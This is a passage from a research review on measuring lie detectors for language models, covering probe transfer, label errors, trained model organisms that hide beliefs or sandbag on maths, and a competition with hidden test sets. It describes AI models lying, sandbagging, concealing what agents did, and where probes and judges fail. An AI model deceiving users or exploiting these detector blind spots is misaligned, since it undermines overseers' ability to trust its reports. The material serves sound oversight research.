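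Increasing the training set from 100 to 3,000 answers improved performance on instructed deception, with the largest probes' average rising from 0.94 to 0.99. Average transfer was flat at first and then fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67, so the gap widened. The separate results varied much more. These are the two largest gains and the two largest losses for probes that could read activations:

| Model and target | Change in AUROC from 100 to 3,000 answers |
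|---|---|
| Gemma, convincing game | +0.07 |
| Qwen, harm-pressure choice | +0.07 |
| Llama, knowledge report | −0.12 |
| Mistral, harm-pressure choice | −0.16 |

More data helped on harm-pressure choice for Qwen and hurt for Mistral, so a user could not have predicted the effect for one model from an average or from another model's result. The extra data also had little variety, because each model had only about 300 statements for training and the largest training sets mostly added more answers to those same statements. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that variety matters more than quantity, and it leaves open whether 3,000 answers about different subjects would have transferred better.

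Making the probes 25 times larger raised transfer slightly, by 0.03 on average. Giving them more access to the model had mixed effects. On harm-pressure choice, probes given only the text and eight summary statistics, mostly about word probabilities, transferred better than probes also given the activations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the activations contain more information specific to the training lies, which gives a probe more to overfit.

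The average of 0.67 also depends on how the tests are counted. It covers eleven combinations of model and target, and six of these come from the knowledge-report dataset, because replies that deny knowledge are tested both within the full dataset and separately. Counting each dataset once per model could give a different average from the same probes.

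## Checking that labels and contrasts measure belief

A correctly calculated AUROC can still mislead if the labels are wrong or if they always coincide with something else the probe could be detecting. Lie detection is prone to both problems because its labels are supposed to reflect what a model believes, which nobody can observe directly.

Wrong labels may affect the harm-pressure choice dataset in Liars' Bench, where a model picks a wrong answer for a user who wants to build a weapon. *Did You Lie* (Cooney, Africa and Irving) checked the question bank behind this dataset using a language model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. This checking model flagged 20% of the official answers as incorrect, and a further 10% of the questions as ambiguous or as having several correct answers or none. Among Llama's replies in the dataset itself, it disagreed with the official answer for 34% of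 those labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

Suppose that a share *a* of the "lies" are really honest and a share *b* of the "honest" replies are really lies. The expected AUROC of a perfect detector is then

1 − (a + b)/2

which comes to about 0.77 if every disagreement meant a wrong label. The real effect is probably smaller. A model that consistently picks the official answer when asked neutrally, and a different one under pressure, has contradicted itself even if the official answer is wrong. Still, label errors might help explain why the probe that Moustafa and colleagues trained on half of this dataset reached only 0.82, when the same method reached at least 0.95 on three others.

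### Apparent lies with other explanations

Some label errors are harder to fix than a wrong answer key. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three other explanations for behaviour that looks like strategic deception.

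Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape, and an opossum plays dead automatically. A dog that whines at the door without needing to go out may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts because of what the opponent will believe. We could test the dog by seeing whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can similarly vary a prompt to see whether a model still misleads when doing so would achieve nothing. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever it sees a particular name is probably more like the opossum. A detector of strategic deception could correctly give its answers a low score, and the test would count them as missed lies.

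A model may also make a false statement because it is role-playing. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) was designed to separate honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it believes. In one of its scenarios, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach and described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. MASK would label this reply a lie. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers or engineers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. But the question may have drawn Gemini's attention to how artificial the scenarios were, so its answers don't establish what it represented while replying to the original prompts.

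MASK's labels can also miss lies. In another scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation. The model admitted that they knew but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were. MASK labeled this reply "honest" because it checks only whether a reply contradicts one chosen statement, here that the staff know about the rodents. Such errors matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

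The third explanation is that the prompt changes what the model believes. In a test adapted from the convincing game in Liars' Bench, Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. When later told to stop role-playing and describe itself, Gemini usually still claimed to be Qwen. It identified itself as Gemini only after extensive questioning and strong evidence, or after prompts resembling those used to get round safety training. A request to stop role-playing was usually enough after MASK's scenarios, or when the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt without "Pretend" seems to change Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen is sincere, although it contradicts what Gemini normally says. The evidence is suggestive at best, since a model that was lying would also keep claiming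 to be Qwen.

### Replies and workarounds

Some researchers accept these difficulties but think lie detection is tractable if it targets statements the model believes to be false, whatever the motive. They argue that, for many facts, experimenters can measure whether a model believes them, and that it's useful to know when a model asserts something it thinks is untrue. On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins and colleagues make a similar argument about their factual lies: if a model reverses its neutral answer under pressure and then stands by the new answer when challenged, something has gone wrong, whether one calls it lying or inconsistency.

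This removes the need to establish intent, but belief must still be established. A model can make a false statement by reflex, as part of a story, or because the prompt has changed its belief. Whether the statement counts as a lie therefore depends partly on when the model must hold the contradictory belief. Liars' Bench looks at what a model asserts in neutral contexts, whereas Cooney and colleagues require the model to know that it is lying when it lies. Gemini's claim to be Qwen would be a lie by the first standard but possibly not by the second, so the same detector score could count as a success or a failure.

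Written reasoning can show that some answers are lies, because a model sometimes writes out a plan to deceive before it answers. But if experimenters take all their labels from the reasoning, they will label every lie the reasoning doesn't mention as honest, and a detector that only looks for mentions of deception will appear perfect.

Casademunt and colleagues (2026) look for lies that no experimenter trained into the model. They use open-weight models that Chinese developers trained to censor political topics. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. These falsehoods are more natural examples than those set off by a trigger word, though they could still be reflexes rather than lies.

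Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models would play a game that rewards lying, and only one would have a lie detector. If that player won more often, the detector would be providing useful information. The detector could still succeed by learning a shortcut, such as which role in the game usually lies, so they also recommend testing it on related games.

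They are more hopeful about models that act as well as talk, because an agent, like a person, can be observed acting on a belief that it denies having. With a chatbot, the apparent lie and the evidence for the belief are both just text.

### Models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues used this idea to build better model organisms. They first surveyed seven existing families. For three, the developers had checked only that the models behaved as intended, and one of those teams said its models probably did not think of themselves as sandbagging. For three others, the developers had kept the secret or the test triggers out of the training data, but the models could still have learned an association instead of a belief.

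The best evidence was for models trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it, but Cooney and colleagues found weaknesses even in these when they tried new tasks. One model that was supposed to believe the user was female treated the user as male 23% of the time. Many existing model organisms are also built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose self-reports are unreliable. Without any special training, it falsely claimed to have each of four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

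The team then trained 13 new organisms from those two Qwen models, which have 27 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer. Two of the seven designs hold a belief about the user's gender, and another makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions asked in English. The others fabricate citations, promote themselves, dodge requests that could increase animal suffering, or give uncritical praise to Anthropic researchers. For each design, Cooney and colleagues described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's responses. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the responses, and the team then trained the model on them without the prompt.

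They kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly expressed the hidden belief. For example, when asked directly about the user's gender, one model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female but should deny this, and then denies it. Since the training data included such reasoning, a model might have learned to write it without holding the belief.

To check for this, the researchers set new tasks that depended on the belief but didn't mention it. One was to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective must be masculine or feminine. The gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

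Cooney and colleagues point out that this approach is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can already detect.

### Instructed lies and trained-in lies

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues built Varied Deception, a set of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions that the model gets right under a neutral prompt. It uses 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying, through methods such as pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also tell the model to maintain the lie if challenged. The researchers trust these labels less than the organisms' labels, because a role-play prompt may change what the model believes.

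They tested four detectors:

- an instruction-pair probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues
- a follow-up probe, trained on activations at the model's answer to "did you lie?"
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-no questions after the statement and uses the probabilities of the answers
- a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt

On instructed lies, all four did better on more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The trend only loosely predicts accuracy on a single model. For example, the follow-up probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on Qwen 3.5 27B but only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the highest-ranked model on the index. Part of the judge's trend comes from older Llama and Gemma models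 that do not write out reasoning for it to read, which account for its four lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60.

Trained-in lies were much harder to detect. These are median scores for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
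| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Thresholds account for part of the drop. On trained-in lies, the two probes have the same median AUROC, but the instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance. Its scores still distinguish lies from honest answers somewhat, but a threshold chosen to flag 1% of ordinary answers separates them poorly. When Cooney and colleagues corrected what they considered an error in the original instruction-pair study's threshold code, the share of role-play lies caught fell from 96% to 73.2%.

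Training may not be the only cause of the drop either. The researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B with the gender instructions instead of fine-tuning it to follow them. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed at about chance, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether it is prompted or trained. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure on the trained one.

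The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained-in lies. However, the researchers had selected those lies because the model's reasoning revealed its hidden belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. They acknowledge that this favours the judge, so 0.82 is a poor estimate of its accuracy on a model whose reasoning does not reveal its beliefs. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, but might still be useful alongside other auditing tools.

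Even these model organisms may differ from models that learn to lie in other ways, since they learned from responses that were originally produced by prompting. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning. This usually had almost the same later effects as training on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted the model's knowledge led to little dishonesty elsewhere. A model can apparently learn to produce falsehoods without becoming generally deceptive. In that case, its lies may have little in common with instructed lies that a probe could detect.

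### When truth and compliance always agree

Correct labels do not guarantee a meaningful score. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. Now imagine two perfect probes, one that reads the secret value and one that reads the answer the rules require:

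| Who asks | Secret value | Required answer | Score of truth probe | Score of compliance probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the ally rows alone, both probes have an AUROC of 1, and no amount of extra ally data would distinguish them. The labels for "truth" and "required answer" are also identical on those rows, so fitting a probe to either gives the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

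On the rival rows, where the two labels are always opposite, the truth probe has an AUROC of 1 against the secret value and the compliance probe has an AUROC of 0. Any probe's AUROCs against the two labels add up to 1 on these rows, so a probe that scores 0.1 against the secret value scores 0.9 against the compliance label. As with the quirky models, pooling all the rows would hide the difference between the probes, because the compliance probe's AUROC against the secret value would be 0.5.

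Jayabahu tested probes on a Gemma 2 9B model trained with rewards until it gave false answers in every trial with a rival. To keep the probes from relying on the output symbol, Jayabahu randomly assigned letters to the two answers in each prompt. At the final layer, probes trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 using the same activations. Someone who saw only the first figure might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

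The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the second set of probes had about twice as many training examples. Those probes might also have read a stored copy of the value, which appears in the prompt. In a harder version, the model must work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation was at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model but reached 1.000 at deeper layers, which is hard to explain by copying. But none of the models in this version lied reliably to rivals.

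Training a probe only on allies does not always invert it. In several models, the probe ranked rival trials correctly at earlier layers and inverted only at later ones, which fits Mallen and colleagues' preference for early layers. Ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two models that had learned to give rivals the same answer every time, which was false about half the time.

Refitting the probe for each condition causes a related problem when experimenters compare conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B fourteen differently worded instructions to mislead rivals. Refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single probe fitted under a separate reference instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On the most extreme wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the single probe scored 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally example correctly.

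#### Measuring the overlap

Instruction-pair probes face a partial version of this problem. When a model writes its own answers, the label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied" at the rate

½[(1 − h) + d]

where *h* is the share of lies after the honest instruction and *d* is the share after the deceptive one. For one Gemma model, *h* was 0 and *d* was 0.89, so the labels agreed on 94.5% of trials. Only the other 5.5% can show which of the two a probe detects. An experimenter who wants 25 such examples would need about 455 trials on average. If the labels agreed on 99% of trials, the number would be 2,500, and if they always agreed, no number would be enough.

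Jayabahu recommends that experimenters:

- train truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts where labels exist, and otherwise not treat a score below 0.5 as proof that the truth has gone
- report one fixed probe's scores across conditions alongside those of refitted probes
- vary the output symbol independently of the answer's meaning
- report how often the model lies separately for each true answer, which would expose a model that always gives the same one
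- match token positions between chat formats and report uncertainty

The first recommendation is the most important. It is also the hardest to follow, because someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying has no labelled lies from it. Experimenters can create the missing combinations artificially, as Ying and colleagues did with their expectation-inverted dataset, but the probe may then learn something specific to the artificial examples.

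### Eight earlier probes and fifteen characters

Von Klinski and colleagues applied the same reasoning to published probes. Three models answered 1,486 questions both in character and as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 responses. The 15 characters include an astrologer, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. The researchers defined false answers given in character as lies, because they reasoned that a false claim can harm a user whatever led the model to make it.

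These are the AUROCs of the eight earlier probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The first two score columns use the characters' answers. In the other three columns, the wrong answer always has a feature that often accompanies the truth in training data.

| What the probe was trained to separate | Original prompts | Both answers after character's prompt | Wrong answer likelier | Wrong answer matches character's belief | Wrong answer obeys format |
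|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, no chat format | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honesty and deceit in role-play stories | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Honest and lying answers, read at "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
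| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The right-hand column resembles the rival rows in Jayabahu's game. The false answer is always the one that follows the formatting instruction, so a truth score of 0.03 is also a compliance score of 0.97. The test requires square brackets in some examples and round ones in others, so a preference for one type of bracket can't explain the score.

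The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt was the most consistent of the earlier probes when both answers followed the character's prompt, scoring 0.90 on Llama, 0.93 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.96 on Gemma 4 31B. But training on matched prompts removes only one shortcut. On the formatting test, the probe scored 0.03 on Llama, 0.99 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.36 on Gemma 4 31B, so the direction of its errors depends on the model.

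Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether the probes failed because the experimenters had inserted an answer the model would not have given in character. They placed both answers after the helpful assistant's prompt, which also makes one of them unnatural. The "did you lie?" probe then scored 0.99 instead of 0.33, so unnatural text alone does not explain its failure. But after this prompt, the true answer is again the likely and obedient one, which would help a probe that relied on likelihood or obedience.

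Their own probe succeeds partly because it reads the marker at the end of the text instead of the last word. Making this change to the probe trained on plain true and false statements raised its score on the characters' original answers from 0.63 to 0.90. Reformatting the statements as chats made little further difference. Adding questions with instructions to give a wrong answer raised the score to 0.98, and the score on the formatting test from 0.11 to 1.00. These questions supply the cases missing from the training data, and they don't require the model to lie spontaneously because the experimenters insert both answers themselves.

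The new probe did worst on fictional characters. When both answers followed the character's prompt, it scored 0.69 on Gemma 3 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may store facts about well-documented fictional worlds closely entangled with facts about the real world. But one of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal, and "yes" is correct in the world the prompt describes. The researchers still define that answer as a lie, whereas Smith and colleagues would question whether a statement made within a fiction should count as false.

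## Aletheia's Quest: hidden test sets from independent teams

Von Klinski and colleagues designed their own tests, so they knew which shortcuts their new probe had to avoid. Someone who applies a probe to a new model doesn't know this. In Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition held in July 2026, one group produced the lies and another built the detectors without seeing the final test data. It is probably the closest anyone has come to testing lie detectors on a target their builders did not anticipate.

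### Rules, tracks and data

Cadenza Labs, NDIF, and Schmidt Sciences recruited nine independent teams to make the datasets. The call for proposals, Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, offered each team a $10,000 stipend, up to $2,000 for computing, and another $15,000 for a dataset that met a specification agreed with the organisers. The lies had to be on-policy and hard for current methods to detect, and the teams had to keep the datasets private until the competition ended. Unlike some researchers testing their own probes, the teams therefore had a reason to look for weaknesses in detectors.

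Detector builders submitted their code in a notebook. The organisers ran it on the hidden datasets and ranked the entries by mean AUROC. The models ran on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which gives researchers remote access to the activations of large models.

The competition had two tracks. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, ask the suspect model further questions and consult a smaller judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the white-box track, it could also read the suspect model's activations and output probabilities. No detector could use the internet, and each had at most 30 minutes for a dataset of 400 conversations. The organisers wanted to find out how much access to a model's internals adds to black-box methods.

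The suspect models came from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Nemotron 3 Super families and had between 27 and 120 billion parameters. The organisers also included fine-tuned versions that lied in different styles. One version of Gemma, for example, called Somalia a delicious type of pasta.

Builders received labelled development data from these models. EleutherAI took part, and its August 2026 retrospective gives an example lie from each of 23 development datasets. All 23 examples are false answers about general knowledge, and most are short.

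Builders could submit a detector every 30 minutes and see its score on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, whose contents the organisers kept secret. The organisers originally planned to use Liars' Bench for validation, which would have let anyone tune a detector directly on the validation labels.

### An easy dataset and a hard one

The organisers supplied several baselines, including a judge that reads the conversation and three probes. Two of the probes share their names with probes in Liars' Bench, and the third seems to follow the method in *Did You Lie*. These are their AUROCs, along with those of EleutherAI's final entries:

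| Detector | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| Mean Probe | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Follow-Up Probe | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie" probe | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The judge averaged 0.961 on Iris, which left almost no room for improvement, but it was close to chance on Notus. Builders with only one of these test sets might have concluded either that a small model reading transcripts could nearly solve lie detection or that the idea was not worth pursuing.

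The probes' scores on Iris ranged from 0.34 to 0.99 and depended heavily on the suspect model. All three probes worked on Qwen, none beat chance on Nemotron, and one ranked Gemma's answers backwards.

For the first three weeks, the leaderboard ranked entries by balanced accuracy, and on that metric Iris looked far from solved. The judge scored only 0.821 because its threshold was poor, and the Mean Probe scored 0.635 on Qwen despite an AUROC of 0.95. After week three, the organisers switched the leaderboard to AUROC. They had already announced in June that the final ranking would use AUROC, so choosing a good threshold could improve an entry's early leaderboard position but not its final result.

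EleutherAI's black-box entry raised the permitted judge model's average on Notus from 0.56 to 0.88 by splitting its task into steps. The judge first answered the user's question itself, without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, without the hedging and tone. Finally, it decided twice whether the reply was honest or deceptive, with the two options in opposite orders to cancel any preference for one position. The method is close to fact-checking, so it would have trouble telling a lie from a sincere mistake.

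### What repeated submissions do to a validation set

EleutherAI led the leaderboard at the end of the second week, after 26 submissions. It used most of its submissions to test hypotheses and changed its method when a result was informative. Iris and Notus therefore gradually became development data, although the team never saw any conversations from either.

Near the end, entries differed by a few thousandths of AUROC, too little to choose between them. If each of the six combinations of model and dataset had 400 conversations, half of them lies, an average AUROC of 0.945 would have a margin of error of about ±0.01. Comparing two detectors on the same conversations cancels some of this error. EleutherAI also warns that two entries with almost the same score could behave very differently on a kind of deception new to both.

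Choosing the highest-scoring of many detectors also inflates its score. Under the same assumptions, the best of 26 equally good detectors with independent errors would appear about 0.01 better than it is. The real effect is probably smaller, because successive versions of one method make similar errors. Scoring the chosen detector on new conversations from Iris and Notus would remove this inflation.

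Testing whether a team has adapted its method to the particular lies in Iris and Notus requires datasets with different lies, not just new conversations of the same kind. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that traditional benchmarks are inadequate for models with almost unlimited inputs and outputs. For lie detection, a competition improves on a benchmark mainly if its final test contains different kinds of lies from the leaderboard datasets.

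### A battery of 28 distributions

After the leaderboard stopped being useful, EleutherAI assembled its own 28 test datasets, with 6,168 rows in total, or about 220 each. It took some from Liars' Bench, *Did You Lie*, TruthfulQA and other existing collections, and wrote others itself. The datasets cover factual lies, denials of knowledge, secrets, sandbagging, agents that conceal what they did, hidden traits and hallucinations.

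During the competition, the team trained more than ten linear probes, mostly by taking the difference in means on the development data. A typical probe did well on that data but fell to chance or below on the leaderboard. Afterwards, the team ran five fixed probes on the battery. Each did very well on some datasets but scored below chance by a statistically significant margin on at least one.

Some low scores are expected across 28 datasets. Without a correction for multiple tests, a probe that scored at random would have about a 50% chance of at least one significant inversion. But the chance that five such probes would all have one is only about 3%, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The hallucination data is a questionable test for a lie detector, because a model that invents a fact may believe it.

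EleutherAI's white-box entry used only one probe. Its direction is the difference between cases where a model followed an instruction to lie and cases where it stayed honest despite it. The probe affected the result only when a conversation included tool use and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

### Results on the hidden datasets

On the last day, a team called SAIN overtook EleutherAI on both leaderboards, with an AUROC of about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. The final ranking then depended on ten hidden datasets. The organisers promised a competition report but do not seem to have published one by early December 2026. They did publish scores, and Al Zami and colleagues used these to see where their own detectors would have placed among 30 entries. Al Zami's team could run its detectors on eight of the ten datasets, so it recalculated every entry's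 average over those eight.

The top entry averaged 0.868 on the hidden datasets, about 0.10 below the best score on the white-box leaderboard. We can't attribute the whole difference to overfitting, because the hidden datasets may be harder and the two scores may belong to different teams. The winner of the white-box track had the suspect model judge its own conversation.

The next table compares the best entry on each of five hidden datasets with two detectors from Al Zami and colleagues. The first is an instruction-pair probe. The second, which did well on Llama in Liars' Bench, uses the difference between deceptive and honest characters.

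| Hidden dataset | Best entry on that dataset | Instruction-pair probe | Deceptive minus honest characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender secret (F) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Gender secret (M) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Hallucinated citations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Echoblast | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Blood on the Clocktower | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| **Average of all eight** | **0.90** | **0.78** | **0.71** |

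The overall winner averaged 0.868, and choosing the best entry separately for each dataset would raise that only to 0.901. But no entry did well on Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players bluff about their secret roles. The best entry scored 0.610 on this dataset, while about one in 40 random directions in the model's activations scored above 0.625.

The entries' near-perfect scores on the gender secret show that hidden test data can still contain a familiar kind of lie. Liars' Bench already included a model that hides the user's gender, so builders could have prepared for that lie without seeing these conversations.

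The instruction-pair probe would have placed fifth, which is surprisingly high for such a simple method, but it may have had an advantage. Al Zami and colleagues read the activations of the fine-tuned models that produced the lies. It is unclear whether the official system applied the fine-tuning when entries read the Qwen models' activations. If it did not, those entries were reading activations from models that had not produced the lies.

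Al Zami and colleagues followed the competition's starter kit and removed the suspect models' written reasoning before scoring the conversations. When they kept the reasoning, the character-based detector's score rose from 0.705 to 0.799, which would have moved the detector from 11th place to third.

Before reading any test data, Al Zami and colleagues had committed to a different main detector, which combines the characters with a second direction meant to track what the model knows. It had averaged 0.91 on Llama's five datasets in Liars' Bench but scored only 0.657 on the hidden ones, placing 16th. On Echoblast it inverted, scoring 0.189. The suspect models also differed, so the new lies may not be the only reason for the drop.

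### Identical replies and shared knowledge

The competition has not yet shown how much access to activations helps. EleutherAI's white-box entry beat its black-box entry by only 0.019 on the leaderboard, and much of that difference may come from also adding the suspect model's yes-or-no verdict on its own conversation. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* is a linear probe on the judge's activations as the judge reads the conversation, and does not use the suspect model's activations.

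Judges can also detect some lies when the conversation seems to contain no evidence. EleutherAI asked Gemma 3 27B several hundred trivia questions, five times each, and kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. The team then added the same reply to all 120, so the wording could not help a detector: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." They labelled this reply a lie when Gemma knew the answer and honest when it did not.

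Judges from three model families nevertheless had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76, whereas random scoring on a test this size would usually give an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60. They probably relied on their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. Qwen 3.5 9B's success or failure at answering a question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, higher than that of any judge's verdicts. When the team compared only questions for which the judge's own knowledge was the same, the judge's verdicts were indistinguishable from chance, although a test of 120 conversations could miss a small effect. Judges also performed at chance when a model denied knowing something about itself, a claim they could not check against outside facts.

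This works because language models learn from much the same text. When one of the two models could not correctly answer a trivia question, the other could not either about 96% of the time, compared with a base rate of roughly 23%. Selecting questions that Gemma always or never answered correctly probably made its knowledge easier to guess, because this separates well-known facts from obscure ones. The judge in Liars' Bench, by contrast, could not detect false denials of hazardous knowledge.

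Knowledge of the facts may also explain an early result on the leaderboard. In the first week, one black-box entry reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90, while EleutherAI reached 0.71. The organisers later disqualified the black-box entry for using a stronger judge than the rules allowed.

Even when replies are worded identically, a detector can separate lies from honest replies by the questions rather than by the suspect model's beliefs. This is a problem for Al Zami and colleagues' second direction, which they built by comparing Llama's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions nobody could answer, with the same denial after each. On 190 identically worded denials from Liars' Bench, the direction separated lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.793, while only 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. But, as the researchers acknowledge, the lies and honest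 denials follow different questions, so the direction may be responding to the questions instead of Llama's knowledge.

Experimenters could check for this by measuring how well the labels can be predicted from another model's ability to answer the questions. A probe that did no better than this baseline would provide little evidence that it detects what the suspect model believes. A more demanding test would use facts that only the suspect model knows, or remove facts from the suspect model that other models still know.

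### One definition for every dataset

The teams all worked from the Liars' Bench definition of lying, and each agreed its specification with the same organisers. Independent teams can still produce very different lies, but any flaw in the shared definition affects all ten hidden datasets.

The shared definition of a lie does not require an intention to mislead. EleutherAI quotes an answer from Liars' Bench that correctly places Ankara in Turkey, states that a deceptive answer will follow, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. The benchmark counts this as a lie, although the reader has just learned the truth. A detector of attempts to mislead would be scored as wrong for classifying such an answer as honest, whichever team had written the dataset.

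The definition also excludes deception without a false statement. An agent that sees its tests fail and reports that the code now works is lying, but one that reports everything except the tests may mislead the user just as badly without contradicting anything it believes. Hopkins and colleagues point out on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog that a model can conceal a great deal this way. EleutherAI expects omissions and distorted reports to matter more as agents take on longer tasks, but a dataset that labels only false assertions can't show how often a detector misses these omissions and distortions.

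Labels based on a model's neutral answers may also favour judges over probes, because a judge can often check an answer about a public fact from its own knowledge. EleutherAI suspects that current labelling methods may make it impossible to build a reliable dataset of lies that can be detected only from a model's internals. If that is right, even a fully hidden test set would underestimate what probes can add, because it would leave out the lies where people need probes most.

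## What predicts performance on data not yet seen

A competition with hidden data ranks probes only after their builders have committed to them. Someone who has to choose a probe now needs something to measure in advance. The main candidates differ in what they require from the target:

| Predictor | What the user needs from the target |
|---|---|
| Score on held-out source data | Nothing |
| Score on a dataset left out of training | Nothing |
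| Agreement between classifiers, or their confidence | Unlabelled text |
| Similarity to a probe trained on the target | Labelled text |

The predictor in the bottom row most closely tracks how well truth probes transfer, but computing it requires labels for the target data.

### The score on source data

The simplest approach is to choose whichever probe does best on held-out examples from the source. For image classifiers, this often works remarkably well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on the source against its accuracy on a shifted target. They rescaled both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell-curve function Φ in the AUROC formula. For many shifts, the points then fell almost exactly on a straight line:

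Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996) when 219 models trained on a large photo collection were tested on newly collected photos of the same kinds of object. For a set of smaller images, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimated a = 0.842 and b = −0.216. A model with 90% accuracy on the source would then have about 81% on the target, and one with 95% would have about 88%. The order stays the same, so the model with the higher source accuracy is also the better choice for the target. Longer training and more data moved models along the line.

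Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Among models they trained to spot tumours in tissue images, those with 95% accuracy on the source data ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital.

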